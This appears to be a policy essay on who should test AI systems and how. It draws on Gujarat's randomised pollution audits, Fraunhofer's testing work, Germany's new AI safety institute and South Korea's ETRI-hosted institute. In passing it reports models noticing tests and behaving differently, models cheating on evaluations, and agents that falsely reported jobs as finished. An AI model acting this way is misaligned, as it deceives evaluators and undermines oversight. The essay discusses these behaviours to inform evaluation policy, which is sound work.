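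A licence gives a verifier something to lose, but if developers can choose among several licensed verifiers, the most lenient one has an advantage. Legal protection makes this worse, because it makes a certificate more valuable to the developer however careful the assessment was. Licensing would work only if the state could tell when a verifier had been too lenient, which the Gujarat regulator could not do reliably until someone repeated the measurements.

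The closest equivalent to the Gujarat reform would be a common fund that developers pay into, perhaps in proportion to their spending on computing power. A public body would assign the evaluators and pay them from the fund. The table compares this with the other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Who checks the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | the plant | the plant | the regulator, but rarely in practice |
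| Gujarat, new system | the researchers, at random | a central pool | engineering colleges |
| EU medical devices | the manufacturer | the manufacturer | national authorities and the Commission |
| White House accord | the developer | presumably the developer | nobody specified |
| Licensed verifiers | the developer | presumably the developer | the state |
| Common fund | a public body | all developers | a second evaluator, if the fund pays for one |

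The Gujarat model would need some changes before it could be used to assign evaluators to AI developers. Duflo and colleagues suggest that where an auditor needs a long time to get to know a client, assignments of more than a year may be better. A frontier developer's systems are complicated enough for this to apply. A fixed term of several years, which the developer could neither shorten nor extend, would let the evaluator learn the systems without having to win the next contract. Random assignment also requires a reasonable number of competent evaluators. The Gujarat experiment had 34 to 42 audit firms, and there are probably fewer organisations than that which could examine a frontier model properly.

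### Measuring an AI model a second time

The Gujarat reform depended on cheap repeat measurements. For a few hundred dollars, a second team could visit the same chimney and repeat the procedure with the same equipment. The law also set a limit for each pollutant, so everyone knew what counted as a violation.

Many AI safety tests lack these advantages. The reward-seeking test by Højmark and colleagues, for example, depended on OpenAI's help and extensive retraining. If a second team got a different result, the first team might have been dishonest, the second might have worded the questions differently, or the model might have changed since the first test. Paying evaluators for accuracy would be risky here because, without a reliable measurement to check their results against, the payments could reward them for agreeing with each other.

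The small number of AI companies is another difficulty. With hundreds of plants, the researchers could check a random fifth of the readings and rank the auditors by accuracy. Six developers would provide far too few audits to rank auditors reliably, although an evaluator could run many tests on each model.

Unannounced tests are also harder to arrange for AI. Plants in Gujarat knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters that day, but they did not know when the engineering colleges would visit. An evaluator can hardly test a model unannounced if it needs the developer to set up access. Even if the developer does not prepare, the model may detect the test and behave differently.

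Some parts of an AI audit are easier to repeat than others. A second team could rerun a fixed set of questions on a saved copy of the model, try to reproduce a security flaw, or check records to see whether the company followed its own safety procedures. A scheme of repeat checks could start with these, but it would then be weakest on whether a model has hidden goals, which is also where a lenient evaluator would be hardest to catch.

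### Whether public funding is enough

A publicly funded institute does not need a developer's fee, which removes one reason for leniency. But the Gujarat reform also took away the plants' power to dismiss their auditors, and public funding does not stop developers from refusing an institute access. An institute that depends on their goodwill for access has much the same reason to be lenient as an auditor that wants another contract. If it also relied on companies for about a third of its income, as Fraunhofer does, it would have both reasons.

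A legal right of access would come closer to what the Gujarat researchers did. A common fund could also help if developers had to take part and could not choose their evaluators. If the fund were voluntary, the developers with the most to hide could leave, just as some plants in Gujarat submitted no audits.

A public institute could also check the work of private AI auditors, as the engineering colleges did with auditors in Gujarat. The colleges were certified to audit a different category of plant, so they did not compete for the business of the plants in the experiment. They checked only a sample of the other auditors' work, and an institute that did the same would need fewer staff than one that audited every developer itself. It would need to see the auditors' evidence, keep saved versions of the models available for repeat tests, and be free to report what an auditor missed. Someone would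 also have to act on the results. In Gujarat, the plants that cut their pollution were the ones that faced severe penalties, and the White House accord has none.

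## AI product testing in Germany and the EU, and Germany's new AI safety institute

German applied research institutes were testing AI in ordinary products before any government had an AI safety institute. Products such as a factory robot or a camera that inspects castings are easier to test than frontier models. They have a definite job, their makers are usually willing to hand them over, and testers can count many of their failures. Frontier models have few of these advantages. When the German government set up an institute to examine them in 2026, it used two authorities, the national cybersecurity office and the network regulator, rather than starting from Fraunhofer or another research organisation.

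### Fraunhofer's test catalogue

Fraunhofer IAIS, an institute near Bonn that works on machine learning, published a catalogue for assessing AI systems in 2021. The catalogue came out of an AI certification project funded by the state of North Rhine-Westphalia. It covers six aims: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. An aim such as reliability can't be measured directly, so most of the catalogue breaks these aims down into things that an assessor can check.

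The assessor first rates the need for protection for each aim as low, medium or high, based on how much harm a failure could do. An aim rated low needs little further work. The assessor divides any other aim into risk areas, which for reliability include performance under normal conditions, robustness to disturbances, error handling and changes over time. For each area, the developer describes what could go wrong, sets a target, and then documents what it has done about the risk in the training data, the model, the surrounding equipment and daily operation. Finally, the assessor judges whether the evidence is good enough and whether progress on one aim has set back another aim too much.

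Suppose a foundry wants a camera system to find cracks in brake parts. A missed crack could kill someone, so the need for protection is high, and the developer sets a target of missing fewer than 1% of cracked parts. In a test on 1,000 cracked parts, the system misses six, or 0.6%. With so few misses, the developer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1.2%, which doesn't show that the system meets the target. If the system misses 18 parts in a test of 3,000, the measured rate is the same, but the upper limit falls to about 0.9%, which is within the target.

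These tests cover normal conditions. When the developer dims the lamps to test robustness, the system might miss 4% of the cracks. The developer could add darker pictures to the training data, or fit a light sensor that diverts parts to a human inspector whenever a lamp fails. The developer would record where the test parts came from, the results in good and bad light, and who has to respond to the sensor. An outside assessor would work mainly from this record.

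The catalogue does not set the 1% target. No single figure would suit both brake parts and job applications, but leaving the choice to developers lets them pick a target their system already meets. The file may also be wrong. TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's breast implants on the basis of design documents that did not match what the implants contained, so an assessor of the brake system would do well to pick some of the test parts itself.

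The catalogue's route into wider use is through the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity authority, and the standards committees. Fraunhofer IAIS and BSI agreed in 2020 to develop test methods for AI together. Fraunhofer's Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin holds a yearly workshop with BSI and the association of the TÜV testing companies on how far AI systems can be audited. DIN, the German standards body, took part in the project behind the catalogue, and Fraunhofer staff helped with the testing section of the national roadmap for AI standards. German experts then take proposals to the joint AI committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, and to its international counterpart under ISO and IEC.

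It is hard to tell how much the catalogue influenced the European committee's wording. Its six aims resemble a list of requirements that an EU expert group published in 2019, so the committee could have arrived at similar wording without it. Public funding did remove royalties as an obstacle to using the catalogue, which is free for anyone to use, whereas Fraunhofer and its partners charged royalties on MP3.

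### A safety architecture for Hitachi

From August 2024 to March 2025, Fraunhofer IKS in Munich worked for the Japanese company Hitachi on making AI components safe for use in manufacturing. The institute's project description, *Sicherheitsarchitektur für KI-Komponenten in der Produktion* (2026), explains that most manufacturing robots follow fixed programs and cannot adjust when the material or the task changes. An AI controller can adjust, but nobody can guarantee what it will do, which is a serious problem if people work beside the robot.

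The researchers studied a simplified case in a simulator, where a robot arm had to move an object to a target position while a human worker reached into the same space in different ways. They trained the controller by reinforcement learning, so it learned to plan its movements by trial and error. They then followed ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, to work out step by step which factors on a list of general AI risks affected this system. For each remaining risk, they chose a countermeasure that would work while the robot was running.

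The countermeasures form what the institute calls an AI Safety Envelope, a design from its earlier research. The envelope surrounds the AI controller with functions that protect, monitor and check it, so that the whole system is reliable enough to use even though the controller itself is no more reliable than before. The approach follows an ISO and IEC technical report on AI in safety-related systems.

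The researchers tested the design in 10,000 simulated scenarios and recorded how often the robot stayed safe and how often it finished the task. They measured both because a robot that never moves is safe but doesn't finish its task. Each countermeasure made the robot safer, and all of them together worked better than any one alone, which suggests that they addressed different risks. But the envelope sometimes intervened when the controller would have finished safely without it. Fraunhofer IKS considered the lost productivity acceptable.

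Here safety research clearly reached a paying client. The architecture existed before the contract, and the project adapted it to a problem Hitachi had. Hitachi also received a development process for adding AI to other safety-critical systems. But the evidence is Fraunhofer's own account of a success, and it concerns a simulated arm rather than robots on a production line. Even 10,000 runs without a collision would show only that the collision rate in similar runs is probably below about 3 in 10,000, and a robot might share its space with a worker hundreds of times a day.

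Hitachi had an obvious reason to commission the work, since manufacturers have little use for a robot that injures people or damages equipment. The danger was also easy to define. A monitor can measure how close the robot's arm is to a person, and stopping the arm is usually safe. Building an envelope around a language model that might deceive its user is much harder, because the monitor would first have to detect the deception.

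### The EU's test facilities

Large companies such as Hitachi can commission a research project. For smaller ones, the European Commission and national governments opened four Testing and Experimentation Facilities in 2023, with a combined budget of more than €220 million over five years. Each is a network of existing sites in several countries.

| Facility | Sector | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| AI-MATTERS | manufacturing | CEA, a French public research organisation |
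| agrifoodTEF | farming and food | Fondazione Bruno Kessler, an Italian research foundation |
| TEF-Health | health care | Charité, Berlin's university hospital |
| Citcom.ai | cities and communities | Technical University of Denmark |

A company brings a product that already works in the laboratory and agrees on a test plan with one of the sites. The maker of a weeding robot, for example, could test it in muddy fields with different crops, which would be expensive to arrange alone. The company receives the results but not a certificate. It must still complete any conformity assessment the law requires, though it should be better prepared.

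Small and medium-sized firms pay reduced prices. EU state aid rules allow public money to cover the full cost of this support, provided the total for one firm stays below €220,000 over three years. This makes the facilities affordable for start-ups but their usefulness harder to judge. A firm may well accept a free test it would never have bought, so the number of firms served would be weak evidence of usefulness. The number that changed or dropped a product because of a test result would be more informative.

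### What the delay of the AI Act does to demand

A manufacturer has its own reasons to test a robot that could stop the production line, but less reason to test whether its recruitment software unfairly rejects some applicants. Demand for fairness tests depends largely on the law.

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Their providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and show that the system is accurate and robust enough for its purpose. For many listed uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, the provider can do the conformity assessment itself. But if a product's safety rules already require outside approval, an authorised body must also assess the AI.

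Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, the National Law Review reported that month. The duties will now apply to listed uses such as recruitment from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. They will apply to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules from 2 August 2028, a delay of one year.

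The delay gives companies less reason to buy a test now, and those with tight budgets can reasonably wait. A laboratory that hired staff for a rush of clients in 2026 has to find other work for them. The five-year funding for the EU's test facilities runs out around the end of 2027, just as the first duties begin and months before the duties for products do. Unless the funding is extended, the discounts could disappear when small firms need them most.

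There was a good reason to wait, though. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act, but CEN and CENELEC missed their April 2025 deadline for finishing the standards. Without them, a laboratory would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy or robustness meant, and its clients might have paid for tests that they later had to repeat. Institutes such as Fraunhofer IAIS can use the extra time to try out the draft methods and compare results between laboratories. However, companies may put off testing in the hope of another delay.

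Other laws still give companies a reason to test. A new EU product liability directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, making it easier for people harmed by a defective AI system to claim compensation from its maker. Germany has also assigned its network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, to coordinate enforcement of the AI Act. Coordination will take some effort because Germany already divides responsibility among many federal, state and industry authorities, according to Bitkom's *AI Act kommt nach Deutschland* (2026), a press release from the country's digital industry association. Established authorities such as the financial regulator keep their own sectors, while the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) says it will supervise the kinds of product that previously had no such authority. If it suspects that a company's documents are wrong, it will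 need a way to test the system, which could make it a customer for Fraunhofer's methods.

### A new institute in twelve weeks

Product tests and the high-risk rules leave out much of what worries governments about frontier models. The European Commission's AI Office supervises those models under the AI Act, but national security remains the responsibility of each member state. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Germany endorsed a plan to support AI safety institutes, but it did little to carry it out for two years.

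*What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) describes a German debate over whether attackers could use Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking abilities, against the country's financial system. *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, from CERTAIN, a German centre for trustworthy AI, says the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to take part in the model's release. Germany depended on what other governments chose to share.

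On 8 June 2026, the National Security Council, chaired by Chancellor Friedrich Merz, decided to create a German AI safety institute. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) had previously done this kind of work, according to Die Zeit's *Bundesregierung gründet Sicherheitsinstitut für künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). Digital minister Karsten Wildberger wanted a body like Britain's that could quickly test new models and advise the government, according to dpa's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*.

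The institute, DE-AISI, officially started in Berlin on 31 August, twelve weeks after the decision. It is "virtual" for now, relying on people and equipment at BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur. BSI deals with cybersecurity and the Bundesnetzagentur with safety more broadly, and together they examine leading models for cyber risks and possible loss of control, according to why.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026). The digital and interior ministries share responsibility for the institute.

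DE-AISI evaluates models, analyses their effects on security and advises the government, but it cannot order companies to do anything. The government wants it to share relevant findings with businesses and civil society, and to exchange information with the French and British institutes and the EU's AI Office.

The announcement gave no budget or staff numbers for the institute, and the two ministries had not answered a question about them when Fame Systems' *Germany Launches AI Safety Institute AISI to Assess AI Risks* (2026) appeared the next day. Eight weeks later the government told parliament that it still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staff or funding, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026), a report by the parliament's news service. The institute is operating, but there is not yet any public evidence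 by which to judge its work.

### How much the institute should cover

The Security Council's decision dealt mainly with cybersecurity. The government has since said that it will widen the institute's remit in a second phase, and that DE-AISI should study the opportunities of AI as well as the risks. It has not said what limits the wider remit will have.

In *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, a position paper from June 2026, the association Bitkom proposes that the institute study only frontier models and their effects on national security and sovereignty. The institute would cover offensive hacking, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. Existing bodies would continue to handle workers' rights, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics. Bitkom argues that a focused institute would find it easier to resist political pressure and build a technical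 reputation.

Researchers at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, prefer a wider remit. According to Wählisch, they want it to include privacy, ethics and human oversight, as well as the use of AI in employment, health care, public services and law enforcement. Three of the researchers had drawn up a detailed plan for a German institute with colleagues from Oxford, Freiburg and the cybersecurity centre CISPA. Kevin Baum, who co-wrote the plan, says Germany should avoid adding another centre to a fragmented field. He wants "a roof with interfaces" to standards bodies, AI developers, industry, researchers and the authorities.

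The wider remit would make better use of Germany's existing expertise. Fraunhofer's experience with product tests is relevant to AI in hospitals and offices, but much less relevant to testing whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. However, a small institute that tried to cover everything from hiring software to biological weapons might do none of it well, and it would duplicate some of the Bundesnetzagentur's work under the AI Act.

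The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, is more concerned about uncertainty over the German institute's role than about its breadth. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) argue that developers need to know whether they are sharing a model with scientists or with a body that might later become a regulator. They would also let the German institute examine specialised models that pose similar dangers to general-purpose ones, such as models trained on genomes that could help design pathogens. They acknowledge that defining "frontier AI" too widely could overstretch the institute.

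The TÜV association (TÜV-Verband), whose members make their living from testing, welcomed the decision in June and asked for close links between research and practice. In *Frontier-KI sicher gestalten*, a white paper with the TÜV companies' AI laboratory, it calls for independent tests, for Germany to build its own testing expertise and for a binding international framework.

These positions fit the organisations' interests. Binding tests would bring work to the TÜV companies. Bitkom's 2,300 members, including most of the large international technology companies, would rather deal with researchers than with another regulator. DFKI could expect a larger role in a broad institute. The companies that DE-AISI will examine have also tried to influence its creation. OpenAI's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), an entry in the parliament's lobbying register, records that OpenAI argued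 for a German institute and offered its experience from other countries. A company could sincerely want a competent public tester, so this lobbying is not evidence of capture, but the government should hear from people who have no stake in how strict the tests are.

### Legal form, pay and location

The institute will struggle to hire people who understand frontier models if it pays ordinary German public salaries. A rule called the *Besserstellungsverbot* normally prevents organisations that depend on federal money from paying their staff more than comparable federal employees earn.

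Pralle and colleagues suggest turning DE-AISI into a GmbH, a limited company, with the federal government as its only owner. Their model is SPRIND, a federal agency for high-risk innovation that is also a GmbH and has had its own law since 2023. SPRIND can decide for itself to pay more than the rule allows when there are compelling reasons, and it can keep 30% of its yearly federal allocation for later years. If DE-AISI could do the same with the €75 million a year that Bitkom proposes, it could hold back €22.5 million, for example to buy computing power when an important model appeared.

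Bitkom also favours a GmbH with an exemption from the pay rule, as does *AI Security Institute* (2025), a lobbying register entry from Kira, a German centre that studies AI risks. Bitkom asks for at least €100 million over the first two years, before the €75 million (roughly what the British institute receives) begins. It would release the money only as the institute recruited leading experts. This condition would prevent an expensive institute with nobody suitable to run it, but good candidates may hesitate to join an institute whose budget depends on whether others join.

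A company's legal form does not provide this flexibility by itself. Parliament would have to write the exemptions into law, as it did for SPRIND. A GmbH would also not be independent of politics, because the government, as its owner, could appoint the director and issue instructions. Wählisch recommends stable funding, open research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient findings, and a founding law could also guarantee all three.

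The location of the second phase is also undecided. Berlin is close to the ministries that the institute advises and is probably the easiest place to recruit. Munich, Dresden, Darmstadt and Bonn have had supporters, but Saarland had the strongest case on research grounds. Its capital, Saarbrücken, already has DFKI, CISPA and two Max Planck Institutes, and the state offered to help with the rent. Pralle and colleagues favour Berlin because much of the work will consist of briefing officials, sometimes on classified matters. An institute that mainly developed new tests would gain more from being in Saarbrücken.

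### Why two authorities and not Fraunhofer or DFKI

The official explanation is efficiency. The government wanted to use existing structures and the technical knowledge of both authorities, according to The Daily Tribune's *Germany to create AI safety agency*. Speed was probably important too, since BSI was already doing some of the work and the ministries could combine its staff with the Bundesnetzagentur's without founding a company or negotiating with an independent research organisation. BSI is also used to handling secret information, while Bitkom expects that a new company would need a change in the law before it could access any.

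Neither Fraunhofer nor DFKI would have been an obviously neutral choice. Fraunhofer depends on industry clients for much of its income. DFKI is a non-profit company with both industrial and public shareholders, and Google became one of them in 2015. It would be awkward for DFKI to lead the government's tests of Google's models, even if it carefully separated the staff. Bitkom opposed using either kind of organisation. It wanted DE-AISI to differ clearly from existing research institutes and to work like a technology start-up inside the government, rather than like a traditional institute or an authority.

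The choice of two authorities avoids dependence on clients, but both BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur have enforcement powers. If a developer lets DE-AISI examine an unreleased model and the staff find a serious weakness, the Bundesnetzagentur could learn of it and ask the European Commission to use its own powers against the developer. Pralle and colleagues worry that developers will foresee this and refuse access from the start. They suggest that DE-AISI share only general findings with the two authorities and keep confidential details about particular developers to itself. This would be hard at present because the institute depends on those authorities for its staff.

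Separating the institute from the regulators might achieve less than its advocates hope. The British institute has no regulatory powers, yet OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly still been unwilling to let it test new models. Bitkom believes that developers voluntarily give access to an institute whose expertise helps them. This is plausible if the institute's findings do not embarrass them too much.

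Being close to a regulator helps when a test finds a serious problem. In Gujarat, honest audits reduced pollution mainly at the plants that had reason to fear severe penalties. Germany has put its testers close to people who can impose penalties, but has so far announced no procedure for passing findings to them. Wählisch asks which authority could demand a correction after a serious finding, and when BSI, the Bundesnetzagentur or the AI Office would have to get involved. The institute may therefore alarm developers as much as a regulator would, yet be unable to make them fix anything.

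Putting a research institute at the core would have reversed these strengths and weaknesses. Fraunhofer cannot impose fines and is used to working under confidentiality agreements, so a developer might be more willing to show it a model. But it would depend entirely on others to act on its results. It has also worked mostly with products whose failures it can define in advance, so it would have had to learn much of the frontier work from the beginning, as BSI and the Bundesnetzagentur must.

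For now, DFKI, Fraunhofer and the German Aerospace Center (DLR) contribute from outside DE-AISI's core, and the government has not announced a formal role for them. DFKI researchers helped design an institute, but the government built it differently. Fraunhofer continues its work on test methods and standards. DLR has its own Institute for AI Safety and Security, which works on the safety of AI in transport, energy, aerospace and industry, according to DLR's *The Institute for AI Safety and Security*.

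Applied research institutes could take a role in DE-AISI's work without running it. DE-AISI might ask Fraunhofer IAIS to repeat a sample of its measurements, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat, or to turn a successful test into a draft standard. Either job would need public money that did not count towards Fraunhofer's target for industry income, and the developer would have to agree to give a second organisation access to its model.

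## South Korea's AI Safety Institute inside the research institute ETRI

In November 2024, South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute as an affiliate of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), an arrangement that Germany avoided. ETRI is a government-funded applied research institute that, like ITRI in Taiwan, develops technology for domestic industry. The South Korean case is the most direct test of whether such an institute can put AI safety research into practice.

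The new institute started in Pangyo, a technology district near Seoul, with eight people on loan from ETRI. At the opening, its director, Kim Myung-joo, said it would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", according to The Asia Business Daily. He also promised that Korean AI companies would face no obstacles when expanding abroad. A consortium of 24 Korean companies, universities and research organisations started the same day, with the institute at its centre.

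### Law, money and staff

The institute is slightly older than the law behind it, the AI Basic Act, which the National Assembly passed in December 2024 and which came into force on 22 January 2026. The Act calls on the science minister to set up, designate or run an institute that studies AI safety risks (Lee 2026, *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*). But the Act gives companies little reason to fear the institute's findings. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. After that, the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and only a few violations can lead to one.

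Kim originally planned for 18 staff by January 2025 and eventually about 30. The American think tank CSIS counted 14 some time after the Act had passed (*AI Security Strategy and South Korea’s Challenges*). In September 2026, the Edaily newspaper report *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026) put the number who carry out technical evaluations at six, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States. The three countries may not count the same kinds of staff, but that would hardly explain so large a gap. The institute was also short of money and computing power.

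The government's draft budget for 2027 set aside 27.4 billion won (about $18 million) for AI safety and trust, according to figures that a member of parliament obtained from the science ministry. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports that the ministry planned to spend 224 times as much on models, computing power and data, up from 36 times as much in 2024.

The ratio overstates the neglect, because more than 60% of the larger sum would buy servers, which are expensive, and the safety budget was due to grow by 36%. Funding for developing safety technology would double to 15.2 billion won, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*. But the safety budget also pays for work on deepfakes and ethics, so the institute can expect only part of it. Its evaluators might benefit more from time on a small fraction of the new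 servers than from a slightly larger grant.

### ETRI's standards for testing AI

ETRI's most complete result is an international document on how to test AI systems, ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, published on 3 November 2025. It adapts an existing series of software testing standards. Testers can check ordinary software against the rules its programmers wrote, but an AI system learns much of its behaviour from data, so testers also need to examine the data and the trained model. According to ETRI, the document adds a testing stage for each, and under it testers should put most of their effort into the most serious risks.

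A hospital system that looks for tumours in X-rays shows what this involves. Testers would first check whether the training images were accurate and represented the hospital's patients, and then measure how often the trained model missed a tumour. The document also describes three more specialised tests:

- Bias testing would compare the error rates for men and women, or for different age groups.
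- Adversarial testing would alter images slightly to see whether the model could be fooled.
- Drift testing would check whether accuracy fell over time, for example after the hospital bought a new scanner.

These are procedures and not pass marks. The hospital or its regulator would still have to decide how many missed tumours were too many.

Jeon Jong-hong of ETRI proposed the document and edited it with Stuart Reid, a software testing expert at STA Testing Consulting, a company that began as an ETRI start-up. Two international committees, one for AI and one for software testing, formed a joint group to develop it, and the work took more than five years. Two public research projects on standards for AI medical devices, supported by Korea's food and drug safety ministry, funded the work.

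ETRI says the document provides the kind of test methods that Korean and EU law require for high-risk AI. That claim is too strong for the EU, at least, because the document is not an official European standard. It is also a technical specification, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or its members are not ready to agree on a full standard. ETRI expects laboratories to use it for official testing, but its announcement names no company, laboratory or regulator that already does.

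ETRI is also leading a standard for red-team testing, in which testers attack an AI system or try to make it misbehave. The standard, ISO/IEC 42119-7, will define common terms, procedures and methods. Work began in March 2025, and the target date is December 2027. The standard is closer to practical use than the general document because ETRI has been trying out a version for medical AI with Asan Medical Center in Seoul, according to The Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness*.

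A third proposal, the Trustworthiness Fact Label, would show consumers how far they can trust an AI system, much as a food label lists sugar and fat. ETRI had proposed it to ISO by August 2025 and was leading its development as the 42117 series. A company could fill in the label itself or have an outside organisation verify it. Filling it in itself would be cheap but not very informative, because the company could choose tests on which its system does well.

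ETRI has formed a consortium for the red-team standard with Naver, KT, LG AI Research, Upstage and other companies. They know how AI products fail, but most of them make such products and would benefit from a weak standard. STA, another member, could sell tests based on a standard it helped write. Foreign experts on the ISO committee limit how far any of them could shape the text in their own favor.

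AI developers have been writing their own safety rules. Jeon told 김 (2026), in *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국'노린다*, that OpenAI and Anthropic often use the word "standard", but that calling a document a standard does not give it authority. He is right that public procedure matters, though ETRI's own document shows that public procedure doesn't guarantee that a standard will be used. In the same article, Park Ji-hwan, head of the Korean company ThinkforBL, suggests that Korea specialise in trying standards out in industry and public services. He compares this with blood pressure, where doctors needed long clinical experience to settle when to treat a patient. An applied research institute with hospital and factory partners is well suited to this work.

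### What the international network has agreed

Government testers have agreed on some methods much faster than ISO has. The Korean institute belongs to an international network in which nine countries and the European Union compare how they evaluate AI. Members met in San Diego in December 2025 to look for points of agreement. They met in Seoul in July 2026 as they completed their first best-practice document, according to the UK AI Security Institute (2026). The members drew heavily on draft guidance from NIST.

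*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is for outside evaluators who use existing tests and have software, often another AI model, grade the answers. An evaluator first writes down why it is testing and exactly what it wants to measure, then looks for a test that measures this and is neither too easy nor too hard.

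Next, the evaluator may adjust the instructions and settings to bring out what the model can do. Tuning them on the same questions used for the final result is likely to make the score too high. The document therefore recommends three separate sets of questions: two to five questions for first experiments, 70 to 80% of the total for tuning, and 20 to 30% for the final result.

With 200 questions, an evaluator might use 4 for first experiments, 150 for tuning and 46 for the result. If a model answers 30 of the 46 correctly, it scores 65% with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so another model that scored 75% would not be clearly better. The document calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says that the number of questions in a set usually matters more than the set's share of the total.

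Evaluators should also check the automatic grader against human judgments, report how uncertain the result is, and keep full records of the model version and settings. They should look for cheating, such as a model searching for the answers online. If two laboratories followed these rules and got different results, they could at least work out why.

The document settles much less about dangerous behaviour. It does not cover red-team tests, tests of AI agents, or tests of how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results, sets no pass marks and is not binding. It does not identify which steps an evaluator with little money should put first, which is a pressing question for a team of six. Another open problem is how to tell that a model has noticed it is being tested when its output doesn't mention it.

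### Forty-two models, none before release

Between January 2025 and April 2026 the institute evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models. In May 2026 it published a list of the models and the subjects of the tests, but no detailed results, according to 이 (2026), *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*. Without detailed results, nobody can use the list to choose or improve a model. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a contribution by Canada's industry department (ISED) to a series by network members, argues that evaluators should publish enough for others to understand and trust their results.

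All 42 models were already available to the public. Money Today's *[Exclusive] Can't verify safety before launch?* reported in August 2026 that the institute had never evaluated a model before its release, and that Korea had no legal or institutional way to get models in advance. British and American government testers had received some models early. Early testing matters because a developer can still delay a model if the test finds a danger that millions of people may otherwise already face by the time of a later test.

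Agreements with the leading developers had not changed this. The science ministry signed one with Google DeepMind in April 2026, the institute signed one with OpenAI on 17 June, and the ministry signed another with Anthropic the next day. They cover shared test methods, Korean-language evaluations, red-team tests of AI agents and information about cyber threats. The ministry did not tell Money Today whether it would introduce testing before release, and nothing reported since August suggests that it has.

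In September, Kim said he would like Korea to evaluate American and Chinese models if the two countries could not inspect each other's. He called this a hope and said Korea would first need frontier technology and better evaluation skills. The institute had spent two years trying to catch up with British methods.

The institute has become more open about its results. On 15 June 2026 it published detailed findings from a test it ran with Singapore's institute to see whether AI agents leak data. Even when following ordinary instructions, agents sometimes looked up sensitive information improperly or passed it on. Agents that were good at their tasks did not necessarily handle data safely, and some reported a job as finished without having run the tool it required. Developers can learn from these mistakes, but the report labels the models only as A, B and C, so customers can't tell which model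 made them.

Kim said that the institute would in future publish almost everything unless the company concerned refused, and that some models might remain anonymous. This right to refuse would let companies block the results that the public most needs to see. Some companies may accept publication to appear confident, but the published reports will probably still give too favourable a picture of the industry.

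### What Kakao did with its evaluation

The institute's main result for a named model is its evaluation of Kanana Essence 1.5, from the Korean internet company Kakao. It worked on the evaluation with Korea's Telecommunications Technology Association (TTA), which develops standards and tests products. MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025) reports that the science ministry announced in December 2025 that Kanana had scored higher on various safety tests than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3.

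Both foreign models dated from mid-2024, so they were an easy comparison by then. Kanana's higher score also does not mean it was safe enough for any particular use. Still, the ministry had a point when it told Money Today that governments rarely publish evaluations of commercial models.

Kakao has since tested newer models on its own safety platform. In August 2026 it announced that two small Kanana-2 models, released three weeks earlier, had scored better overall than Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen in tests for harmful and biased answers, Edaily reported. Kakao used AssurAI, a set of Korean-language tests it had developed with TTA and the university KAIST in a science ministry project.

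Kakao is therefore using a publicly funded test method internally, which is more than most AI safety research achieves. But Kakao had helped to write AssurAI before the ministry published the state evaluation, so the institute may not be the reason it tests its models. Kakao may have kept AssurAI's questions out of its training data, but an outside test with unseen questions, like NIST's for face recognition, would give stronger evidence. It would be more impressive if Kakao had changed or delayed a model because of a bad result, but there is no public sign that it has.

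### The host also develops AI

ETRI is not a neutral host for an AI tester, because it also develops AI. When it redefined its role in November 2026, the first of its six main tasks was to develop core AI technology that everyone can trust and use, according to 김 (2026), in *[ETRI, 출연연 전략연구사업 앞장]AI, 차세대 통신 중심 R&R 재정립...전략연구사업 수행 근간 마련*. It has released Safe LLaVA, a family of models that analyse images and text, together with its own safety benchmark, and advertised the models as ten times safer than global standards. If the AI Safety Institute tested Safe LLaVA and disagreed with that claim, it would have to contradict its parent organisation in public.

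The science ministry has a larger conflict of interest because it oversees ETRI and also pays for the development of national AI models, so a poor safety result for one of them would embarrass it. The ministry's competition to develop a national model is due to have two finalists in February 2027. A separate frontier programme worth 4.7 trillion won will start the next month, as Lee (2026) reports in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*.

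People in the industry suspected that the institute was secretive partly because publishing scores would have shown how far Korean models lagged behind foreign ones. This is speculation by outsiders, and no known document shows that anyone changed or suppressed a result. Still, the institute has an incentive to withhold unfavorable scores. ETRI presents its testing standard as support for "Sovereign AI", the government's plan for Korea to control its own AI technology.

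### Whether ETRI was the right place

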